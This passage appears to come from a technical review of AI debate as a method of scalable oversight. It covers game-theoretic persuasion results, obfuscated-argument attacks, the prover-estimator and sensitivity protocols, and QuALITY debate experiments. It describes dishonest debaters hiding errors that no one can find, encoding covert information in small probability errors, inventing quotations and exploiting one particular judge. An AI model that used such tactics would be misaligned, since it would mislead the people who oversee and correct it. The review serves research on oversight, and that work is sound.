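Economists ask a similar question about lobbyists, lawyers and competing firms. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies what a decision-maker can learn from people with a stake in the decision. As Gentzkow and Kamenica describe the main point in *Competition in Persuasion*, the decision-maker learns the whole truth if claims are verifiable and there is always someone who wants the truth known. Whenever the decision-maker is about to act on a false belief, somebody stands to lose and can produce the fact that corrects it. In a debate between a correct and an incorrect answer, the honest side is always in that position, and even an equally eloquent opponent has no fact to produce in return.

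In later models, each side chooses what to investigate. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022), each side commissions a test, such as an expert report, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The judge knows how both tests work, sees both results and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Ravindran and Cui look for equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own test.

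In a simple example, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer argue before a judge over whether a defendant is guilty or innocent. The prosecutor always wants a conviction, and the defence always wants an acquittal. The judge initially thinks the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, and convicts if that rises to at least 60%. (The threshold comes from Ravindran and Cui's example, and the other numbers are illustrative.)

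With no defence, the prosecutor's best test flags every guilty defendant and two in seven innocent ones, which is half of all defendants. Of those flagged, 60% are guilty, just enough for the judge to convict every flagged defendant. The prosecutor therefore wins half the cases even though only 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge is right 80% of the time.

Now the defence commissions its own test, which exposes about 4% of the guilty and otherwise shows nothing. When it shows nothing, the judge's belief in a flagged defendant's guilt falls from 60% to 59%, so the judge acquits. Convictions fall from half of all cases to about 1%. The prosecutor would have done far better with a perfectly accurate test, which would have led to convictions in 30% of cases.

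The defence cannot leave any doubt either. Suppose its test sometimes proves innocence, but otherwise leaves the judge's belief in guilt at 10% or higher. The prosecutor can then choose a test that flags all of the guilty and 7% of the innocent. A flag raises even a 10% belief to 61%, so every guilty defendant is convicted, along with some innocent ones. The defence would have lost fewer cases with a perfectly accurate test.

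Each side can exploit any doubt the other leaves, so in the only equilibrium, both reveal everything. The judge is then always right, even though neither side cares about the truth and both are equally good at choosing tests.

In Ravindran and Cui's model, full revelation is always an equilibrium, because once one side's test has revealed everything, the other side's test cannot change the outcome. It is the only equilibrium if and only if, for every pair of possible states, at least one side's payoff is a nonlinear function of the judge's belief between them. A side with a linear payoff gains equally from each percentage point of belief, so on average it does not care how much the judge finds out. A payoff is nonlinear if, for example, the judge convicts only when belief in guilt passes a threshold. When one decision-maker picks from a finite list of actions, competition almost always reveals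 at least enough to identify the best one.

This result depends on a wide choice of tests. Ravindran and Cui find that if only a few are available, adding an opponent can leave the judge with less information. A version of the result still holds if each side has just one kind of test but can repeat it without limit, as with clinical trials. They also report Gentzkow and Kamenica's finding that competition never reduces information when each side can freely coordinate its test with the others'.

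The sides in these models choose their tests before they know the results. An AI debater usually reads the evidence before choosing what to present, which is closer to Milgrom and Roberts's setting, where the protection comes from the judge's ability to verify facts.

### Unverifiable claims and shared interests

If the judge cannot verify anything, a debate between equals leaves the verdict to chance. In a debate about how a hidden coin landed, the dishonest debater can say whatever an honest one would have said had the coin landed the other way, so the judge hears the same debate in both cases. The honest debater can gain an advantage only from something a liar cannot imitate, such as a fact the judge can look up or a contradiction the opponent can expose.

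*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two lobbyists and a regulator who is deciding whether to restrict electronic cigarettes. Each of the three wants restrictions under different circumstances. If the lobbyists can commit in advance to how they will report what they learn, and the regulator then picks one of them to consult, the regulator always makes the right decision, and each lobbyist gets the outcome it wants 40% of the time. Without that commitment, both lobbyists may reveal nothing, and neither has a reason to start sharing information. The regulator then has to guess, and each lobbyist gets the outcome it wants 50% of the time.

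Opponents with equal knowledge are also of little use if they want the same thing. In another of Gradwohl and colleagues' examples, a policy is equally likely to be good or bad, and two experts both know which. Each expert has a small chance of being unbiased and is otherwise biased in favour of the policy. A policymaker who listens to both may hear two recommendations to go ahead, whether the policy is good or bad. If each expert has a 1% chance of being unbiased, the policymaker is right only about 51% of the time.

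Listening to only one expert solves the problem. The policymaker sees the reporting rule each expert has committed to, then consults the one who promises to be more informative. Each expert would rather be chosen than leave the decision to a rival who might be unbiased, so each promises to reveal more than the other, until both promise to reveal everything. This works if there is any chance, however small, that an expert is unbiased. It fails if both are certain to be biased, because each is then happy for the other to be chosen.

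The rule that one debater's gain is the other's loss is meant to prevent this kind of shared interest. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seemed honest, but rejected the idea because the debaters could then agree on a consistent set of lies.

### What the proofs assume

All the favourable results assume optimal play. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to find the false half every time. If he once disputes a true half, Alice can tell the truth from then on and win with a false total. She can win this way without being better at counting than Bob. If Bob is right 95% of the time at each step, he would catch her in 81% of debates over 16 numbers, but in only 36% of debates over a million. Finding the false half may also take more computing power than either debater has. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who play nearly optimally will also be nearly honest,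 but they call this "far from a solid argument."

The results also require the debate to end in a claim that the judge can check and that settles the larger question. Halving works for a deterministic simulation because the debaters end up disagreeing about a single step. If the steps involve randomness, a dishonest debater can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the final result is very unlikely. Checking one step then proves little, and Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

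Finally, these results assume a judge who makes no mistakes. The economists' judge updates beliefs perfectly, and the computer scientists' judge never gets the last check wrong. Suppose a judge is right about which numbers below 128 are prime, except that it counts 91 (7 × 13) as one. Asking about numbers at random would reveal the mistake once in 128 tries on average. A perfect liar can exploit it every time by claiming there are 32 primes instead of 31 and, at each halving, placing the extra one in the half that contains 91.

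## When neither side can find the flaw

In the prime-counting debate, a perfect Bob can always find the half of the range that Alice has miscounted. Real AI systems have limited computing power, and two copies of one system have the same limits, so Alice's argument may contain an error that neither she nor Bob can find. This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect the accuracy of verdicts in debates between equals to fall towards chance, and researchers encountered the problem in experiments with people.

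### The human debates

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people who understood a set of physics puzzles debate the answers before judges who did not. One puzzle asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. In *Writeup*, the team set a target of over 90% judge accuracy after at most ten minutes' reading. They wanted more than a small statistical edge because, according to the theory behind debate, honest debaters have a systematic advantage.

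Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. The team therefore made debaters split their arguments into short claims and settle the debate on one of them, much as in the halving rule. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous wording. For example, "the iceberg's displacement" could include or exclude the air bubble, and a debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which claim the opponent attacked. To stop this, the team let debaters question a copy of their opponent that had not seen the later part of the debate. An opponent who changed the meaning of a phrase would then contradict the copy.

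In a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes, Barnes played both sides herself, so the two sides were as evenly matched as possible. She knew that without friction both jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Her dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, by which faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, to argue that one jet would go further. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong, but she could not find the mistake, so her honest side could not point to it.

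### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano named this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update* (2020). Both debaters know that a long argument contains an error, but neither can find the error with the computing power it has.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, but finding its factors would take far more computing power than they have. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime anyway. A number that is not prime must have a factor between 1 and its square root, so she splits that range in half and claims that neither half contains one. Exactly one of these claims is false, but Bob cannot tell which, so he has to guess, and guess again each time Alice splits the half he chose. Reaching a single number takes about a thousand halvings, so he has almost no chance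 of finding the factor.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge in practice, because Bob could explain that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. They also give a general recipe, which has an exact version in formal logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks some statement A that, as far as either debater knows, is 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

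1. A is true.
2. A implies F.

If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. Alice can then support each claim with two more in the same way. To defend A, for example, she picks another uncertain statement B and claims both that B implies A and that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is false, exactly one of these two claims is false, and which one depends on B. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater has any idea which.

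In their physics debates, Barnes and Christiano could build arguments of this sort for every question they studied. They could not find a feature that distinguished these arguments from honest ones, which also became long and depended on many claims at once. For one puzzle, less than half of an honest argument contained around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

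### Why no rule helps the judge

Suppose Alice has made a long argument, and Bob says he is sure it contains an error but cannot say where. Under the rules of the 2019 experiments, the judge assumes an argument is correct if the opponent cannot show a flaw in it, so obfuscated arguments win. If the judge distrusts such arguments instead, Bob can defeat any long, true argument by insisting that it contains an error somewhere. Checking a few claims at random hardly helps. If one of 1,024 claims is false, a judge who checks ten will find it about 1% of the time, and otherwise will see only true claims, as in an honest argument.

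A short calculation shows that no other rule can do better. Suppose half of these arguments are sound and half are obfuscated. Under some rule, the judge accepts a sound argument with probability $a$ and an obfuscated one with probability $b$. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{a}{2} + \frac{1-b}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

Suppose half the arguments are sound, and the judge accepts sound arguments with probability $a$ and flawed ones with probability $b$. If the judge cannot tell them apart, $a = b$ and accuracy is 50%, whether the judge is trusting, is suspicious or tosses a coin. If each flawed argument contains one false claim among 1,024, checking ten claims makes $a = 1$ and $b = 1 - 10/1024$, which raises accuracy to 50.5%. If 70% of the arguments were sound, the judge could be right 70% of the time by accepting everything without hearing a debate.

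In the earlier model, the truth advantage on such questions is zero. Improving both debaters doesn't change this unless Bob becomes able to find the error, or an honest Alice becomes able to convince the judge that Bob would have found an error if there were one. She may know this but have no way to show it. For example, an experienced physicist may feel that one approach to a problem is clean and another messy, but this feeling comes from having solved many problems and is hard to defend in a debate.

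The calculation covers only the questions on which debaters reach this kind of stand-off. If they do so on 40% of questions, and the judge is right on half of those and on 90% of the rest, overall accuracy is 74%. The main question is whether stand-offs become more common as both debaters improve. Theory alone cannot settle this, because Alice can build more intricate arguments as she becomes more capable, but Bob can also find the flaws in more of them as he improves.

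The human experiments give some reason for concern because obfuscated arguments arose without anyone planning them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* takes this as a sign that debaters may drift towards such arguments in some settings. But the evidence comes from one small team working on a handful of puzzles, and Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. They were also less sure that the tactic mattered in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater already has many other tricks.

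They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to search for flaws, or robust enough to be wrong only when it contains many flaws. They expected debaters limited to polynomial time to establish only the conclusions in the complexity class MA, which is like NP except that the judge may toss coins while checking the written proof and has a small chance of error. Theorists believe MA is far smaller than PSPACE, the class that debate covers when both sides have unlimited computing power.

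### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) deals with arguments that are small enough to search. As with the circuit of logic gates, Alice writes out every step in advance and the judge checks only the one that Bob disputes, but here the steps need a person's judgement. For an argument of a million steps, each debater does roughly a million steps' worth of work (somewhat more, because of a logarithmic factor), while the judge checks one step.

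Alice can no longer hide an error in a range that neither side has time to search. To argue that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out its factors, she would have to write down every candidate, which she cannot do. The honest debater therefore wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

People often disagree about whether a step is right, so in a fuller version of the protocol Alice predicts how they would vote. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods, and predicts that 75% of people would agree the flaw is there. If Bob disputes this, the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

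The same version also stops a dishonest debater from picking convenient random events, a problem that Irving and colleagues had left open. Alice now states each event's probability, and each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum. The event happens if the result is no larger than the stated probability. Suppose Alice gives a probability of 0.75 and the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81. The sum is 1.43, which becomes 0.43, so the event happens. The result is random as long as one of the numbers is, so a dishonest debater cannot control it.

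With these additions, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and taking the majority verdict of several debates raises this further. The guarantee depends on how sensitive the final answer is to people's judgements. If changing the probability of each judgement by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final answer by less than $K\delta$, the number of human judgements needed grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the argument. That number can still be very large. With $K = 1$, the published protocol needs about 20 million ratings of the one disputed step, because the judge has to tell whether Alice's probability is off by as little as 1/600, though constants in proofs like this are often much larger than necessary.

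The other drawback is the amount of writing required. An AI programmer would have to document how and why every piece of its code works before anyone had questioned any of it. An AI system may also reach a conclusion by a short route that people cannot follow. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a version of the argument that people can judge may be too long for the system to feasibly produce.

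### Making Alice find the error

Prover-estimator debate avoids writing everything out. It goes back to breaking claims down one at a time, but Bob no longer has to say which part is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* first appeared in 2025, and the July 2026 version sets out the rules as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each possible answer is to be right.
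2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it, and Bob gives probabilities for these.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They break that subclaim down in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

If Alice says that one of Bob's probabilities is too high or too low, she wins points in proportion to his error if she is right and loses points in proportion to it if she is wrong. Until the last round, his error is how far his probability for a claim is from the one implied by his probabilities for its parts. In the last round, it is how far his probability is from the human judgement. Bob's score in these rounds is always the negative of Alice's.

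Suppose Alice defends a falsehood with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true. If Alice picks one and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the tenth time, so she averages zero. She also averages zero if she says 90% is too high. To gain on average, Alice would have to know more than Bob about where the error is, and in an obfuscated argument she does not.

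The main theorem extends this to any strategy Alice might use. For each one, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can give probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. Beyond a small error term, she can then earn points only by giving correct answers at the start. An honest Alice can always come out ahead. If Bob lies at first, he must either become inconsistent or disagree with the human judge at the end, and because the stakes rise every round, she then wins back more than she has lost.

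The guarantee for honest Alice holds only if she knows the correct answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, no matter how the errors overlap. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 steps to be true and each has a 1% chance of being false. If exactly one is false every time, the conclusion always fails, so $\rho$ is 100. Without stability, Bob could deny a true conclusion while shifting his probability for each subclaim so slightly that Alice would win almost nothing by contesting it. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right, because the protocol cannot distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones and errs on the side of safety.

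The extra computing power Bob needs includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims Alice uses in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. The guarantee also applies only to the average over many questions, not to each question.

A further weakness is that Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so if she changes hers, he may need a new one. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then finds the best reply. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure for constructing him uses the true answers throughout, so nobody could run it.

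The original version of the theorem was wrong. Its definition of stability used conditional probabilities where it should have used the overall probability of an error in each subclaim. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected the mistake.

### Ruling out fragile arguments

Two of the three, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, are also lead authors on *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026). Its protocol covers the same stable arguments with stronger guarantees and simpler rules. Suppose both sides agree that a claim is true if at least 50 of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it.

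Alice says that 66 papers support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66, or about a quarter. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he has ten of the 66 checked at random, he has a 96% chance of catching at least one lie.

If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single lie can make a false claim look true. Ten random checks would catch the lie only 20% of the time, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure. The October protocol therefore lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses the debate if he is right.

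Theorists measure this sensitivity with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of Alice's answers that would overturn her conclusion if all of them were reversed. Give each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i$ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight:

$$\text{fbs} = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B$$

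With 66 supporting papers, every sensitive block includes at least 17 of them. Each paper therefore needs a weight of only 1/17, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each one is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Fractional block sensitivity | Chance of catching a lie with one check |
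|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 50.5% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 25.8% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 10.9% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

Bob also uses the weights to guide his search. In each round, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and answers them, and her answers must imply the claim under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand. Bob computes the weights. If their total is above an agreed limit $\rho$, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues on it. After $d$ rounds, a person judges the subclaim that remains.

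If Alice's claim is false, reversing all her false answers would overturn it, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their combined weight is at least 1, and the total weight of all answers is at most $\rho$, so Bob has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a false answer. He has to do this $d$ times in a row, so a false claim loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. An honest Alice who has a suitable argument never loses. The judge can therefore repeat the debate many times and reject her claim if she loses even once.

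With $\rho = 4$, five rounds and 99 subclaims per round, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1 in 1,024. If half of Alice's claims are false, running each debate once might give an accuracy of only 50.05%. Repeating each debate about 3,070 times would catch a false claim 95% of the time and raise accuracy to 97.5%. This would require thousands of human judgements per question, but checking every subclaim at the bottom level of the argument would require 9.5 billion.

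Honesty is a dominant strategy under these rules, provided that Alice has a suitable argument. Each debater can follow the honest strategy whatever the other does, and Bob's method of picking subclaims works against any Alice. The guarantee also holds for each individual question. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, this should make training much more stable and tractable than a Stackelberg equilibrium would.

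Bob only has to understand the structure of the argument, so his knowledge of the subject matters little and he need not be as capable as Alice. Some of Chen and colleagues' protocols remove the opponent, and a single system answers the judge's questions about a computation that relies on human judgements. If changing any small fraction $\varepsilon$ of those judgements would not change the result, the judge needs only on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ of them, at least when a cheating system has limited computing power. Unlike the October protocol, theirs need a complete description of the computation at the start. Still, when an argument is this robust, much of the protection comes from its structure and does not require an opponent.

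### How far better rules could go

Nobody can improve much on the October protocol while treating human judgement as a black box that answers questions and reveals nothing about how it works. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves this with a matching lower bound. Suppose every step in an argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least $\rho$, and the questions at the bottom are all different. Bob and the judge can pool their efforts, see the whole argument and question Alice freely. If they can consult human judgement only $m$ times, there is always a true case and a false case between which the difference in their acceptance rates, $a - b$ in the formula above, is at most $m\rho^{-d}$. On an even mix of the two,

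$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m\rho^{-d}}{2}$$

If an argument has five steps, each as fragile as the 50-paper claim, $\rho^d$ is 312.5 million. Even with a million human judgements, accuracy would be at most 50.16%. The decline to chance has therefore been proved for fragile arguments, and cleverer rules of the same kind cannot prevent it.

A solution would have to use some property of the subject or of human judgement. Mathematical proofs, for example, usually fail if any step is false, but a computer can check them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Human judgement is harder to inspect because nobody can read the code behind it.

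Researchers disagree about how much is lost by giving up fragile arguments. The papers behind the two most recent protocols call the restriction natural, because people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements all being right. Barnes and Christiano thought in 2020 that many important decisions had no argument small or robust enough to verify. If they are right, the protocols reject a lot of true claims. If half of all fragile arguments have true conclusions and the judge rejects them all, accuracy on those questions is again 50%, but every mistake is now the rejection of a true claim, which does less harm in training than accepting a false one.

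The guarantees also don't cover what an AI system has learned but cannot argue for. A model trained on millions of examples may predict something correctly without having a chain of subclaims that it could defend one by one. Barnes and Christiano doubted that debate could supervise this kind of knowledge at all.

All three protocols also rely on human judgement being right, at least on average, about the last disputed point. The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can cope with a judge who is wrong about a limited set of questions. Even if a winning honest strategy exists, the debaters may never learn it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes in what the debaters learn.

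Even when the judge reaches the correct verdict, a debater can influence what else the judge learns from the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies the version of the 2023 protocol in which Alice reports probabilities. She can make small errors in her reports without losing the debate, so she can choose those errors to convey information about an unrelated matter. The amount she conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest having Bob also look for errors that lean the same way over many rounds, which limits this tactic but requires more work from the judge.

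## Matched debaters when only they have read the source

Researchers cannot determine from theory how often real debaters will reach a stand-off, so they have held debates on questions with known answers and counted how often the judge was right. In one long series of these experiments, both debaters have read a story that the judge has not. This gap makes the debaters easy to match. The experiments from 2022 to 2024 are dated, since the debaters were people or models no stronger than GPT-4-Turbo, but several tested directly whether the judge's accuracy rises or falls as both debaters improve.

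### The reading task

The stories come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions that Pang and colleagues published in 2022. Most of the stories are science fiction, about 5,000 words long and old enough that few judges have read them. Researchers prefer the hard questions, which most people get wrong after 45 seconds with the story but careful readers get right. Each question has four possible answers, and the debaters usually argue over the correct one and the wrong one that careful readers found most tempting.

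*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes an example about a story in which an alien ship has carried off a group of people. The question is what the ship is mainly concerned with. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both sides quote the same line, in which the ship begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased. The line fits either answer, but the writer defending the wrong one has to add that the masters are probably bounty hunters. The other side points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

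Judges who haven't read the story can do little more than guess before the debate. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges started between 45% and 55% sure of an answer in 91% of cases, so almost all of their accuracy above 50% came from the debate.

### Debates between people

The first experiments found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers, who argued for right and wrong answers about equally often. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, and five times as much if that answer was wrong. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look through the story. With the story alone, they were right 63 to 70% of the time, depending on how the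 researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Adding the quotations raised this to 72 to 74%. Adding the arguments as well brought no further improvement, with judges right 68 to 72% of the time.

In that experiment, neither writer replied to the other. In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments, gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per decision and let them abstain. After reading the counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. With only the story and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain when unsure, the ratio of right to wrong verdicts was the same with and without arguments.

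Neither experiment shows what happens as debaters improve, because the researchers did not compare more and less skilled writers. The writers for both sides came from one pool, so they were roughly matched. The judges could also search the story, so they did not depend on the debaters for their evidence.

In 2023, Michael and colleagues recruited experienced debaters and did not let the judge read the story. Of their 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. The judge could ask questions but lost points for each extra round, which discouraged waiting until the debaters had revealed most of the story. The average debate lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the text. Judges were right in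 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies.

Michael and colleagues also had GPT-4 debate a copy of itself, which allows a rough comparison between weaker and stronger debaters. GPT-4 was clearly weaker. Judges rated it lower than the human debaters for evidence and for answering its opponent, and 35% of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's 87 debates and 84% of the human debates. With samples this small, this difference could easily be due to chance.

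In consultancy, the better arguers made judges less accurate. Judges were right 80% of the time when the consultant was GPT-4 and 74% when it was a person. The people were much better liars. When GPT-4 defended a wrong answer, judges still reached the right one 87% of the time, compared with only 60% when a person defended a wrong answer.

### Debates between copies of a model

In 2024, Khan and colleagues could vary skill more finely because all their debaters were language models. They ranked 20 debaters in a tournament, then had each one debate a copy of itself on a separate set of 400 questions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy rose with the debater's Elo rating. It also rose when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, though both were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo.

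For their main comparison, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo on both sides, writing 16 versions of each argument and submitting the most persuasive.

| What the judge had | LLM judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | not tested |

The accuracies for debate are also the honest copy's win rates. They correspond to a truth advantage of about 200 Elo points with the LLM judge and 346 with human judges. About 70 of the 346 points reflect what people could already guess from the question, and the debate accounts for the other 276 or so.

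Human judges also had some sense of when a debate had not settled the question. Excluding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. That implies the excluded verdicts were about 77% accurate, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. Pooling several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. This would not have happened if most errors had come from questions on which the dishonest side convinced nearly everyone.

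There is less evidence that better debaters help human judges. Khan and colleagues tested human judges with two debaters weaker than GPT-4-Turbo, versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, and the judges were less accurate with both. But their accuracy was very similar with the two, even though Claude 2.1 was rated 139 points above GPT-3.5 and only 62 below GPT-4-Turbo. The ratings came from LLM judges, and people seem to find different things persuasive.

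It is also unclear whether the trend continues among the best of these debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* calls this ambiguous for models at GPT-4's level. Khan and colleagues found that the choice of model affected a debater's rating more than any method of improving its arguments, and that choosing from 32 arguments made GPT-4-Turbo no more persuasive than choosing from 16. Much of the trend therefore comes from comparing different models, and a better model is also better at reading the story.

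### Training and evolving the debaters

Training a single model avoids this difficulty, because its skill can change while its size and design stay the same. The self-play experiment of 2024 started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had learned to debate by imitating transcripts from the experiments of Michael, Khan and their colleagues. Copies of the model then debated each other, and training favoured speeches that made the judge more confident in the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer was right.

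The researchers compared versions of the debater saved at different points in training. The first version won 31% of its debates against the others, and the last won 67%. The 4-percentage-point gain in judge accuracy mentioned earlier is the difference between these two versions on 433 questions. Ansh Radhakrishnan's 2023 attempt to train debaters had produced no significant increase in judge accuracy.

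Four points is a small gain for such a large improvement in skill. In direct debates, the last version beat the first 82.5% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 270 Elo points, while the truth advantage grew by only about 37. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the win rate combines results from both sides of each question. Still, most of what the model learned evidently made it more convincing whichever answer it defended, and accuracy rose because it improved slightly more when defending correct answers.

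In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), researchers improved a model's instructions without changing the model. Qwen 2.5 models debated each other using 35 strategies from seven families, such as logic, authority, flattery and deception, with the same model as judge. After each tournament, the researchers dropped the weaker half of each family (or the stronger half, for the deliberately inept strategies) and had a language model write variations on the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations. To measure accuracy, they had identical copies of the model argue both sides with the same strategy. Higher-rated strategies led to more accurate verdicts in the ten-question run described earlier.

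The results were less reassuring in a run with 100 questions. Logical strategies improved fastest and led for most of that run, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. The correlation with accuracy comes from the smaller run, so it does not show whether the judge became less accurate when deceptive strategies moved ahead.

In one published example, the deceptive strategies that survived were to claim unmatched expertise and widespread support. A debater can make these claims equally well for either answer, so they give no advantage to the debater defending the correct one. The judge's instructions also included no way to check quotations, so a debater could invent them.

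### Where the truth advantage comes from

Khan and colleagues tested how much quotations matter by changing what the debaters could submit. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate when it saw quotations and arguments, and least accurate when it saw only arguments. Genuine quotations gave the honest side an advantage, which shrank when debaters could also explain them. People also did best with quotations and no arguments in the first experiment of 2022.

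Quotations favour the correct answer because the story supports it. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and judged unambiguous, so a debater with the correct answer can usually find a passage that supports it, while the opponent has to rely on lines that look supportive out of context. Skill at searching the text therefore helps the debater with the correct answer more.

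The debaters' behaviour fits this explanation. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, stronger debaters used more genuine quotations, while weaker ones made up more quotations. Self-play training nearly doubled the number of words the model quoted. A model trained as a consultant instead quoted 70% less (though this varied a lot), and the judge became no more accurate. The consultant also learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge it had trained with, while the debaters' improvement carried over almost perfectly to another judge, GPT-4o.

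Even on this task, a quotation check confirms only that certain words appear in the story, not that they mean what the debater says, and no quotation can prove that something never happens. In 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. In 14% of them, it depended on large inferences or guesses beyond the text.

Refutation, which Irving and colleagues expected to be the main benefit of debate, seems to have contributed little. The self-play researchers also had two consultants argue for opposing answers without seeing each other's speeches. The judge's accuracy was 75% after reading both consultants, compared with 77% for debate and 68% with only one consultant. One-round debates, in which neither debater could reply to the other, were as accurate as two-round debates. Khan and colleagues likewise found that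 their LLM judges did best after one or two rounds.

Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing the evidence for both answers. These experiments provide good evidence that true answers are easier to support with quotations from a text, but much weaker evidence that lies are hard to defend against an opponent. One of these claims can be true without the other when there is no hidden text to quote, as in many of the tasks that Kenton and colleagues tested in 2024.

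### Arguing for and against a belief

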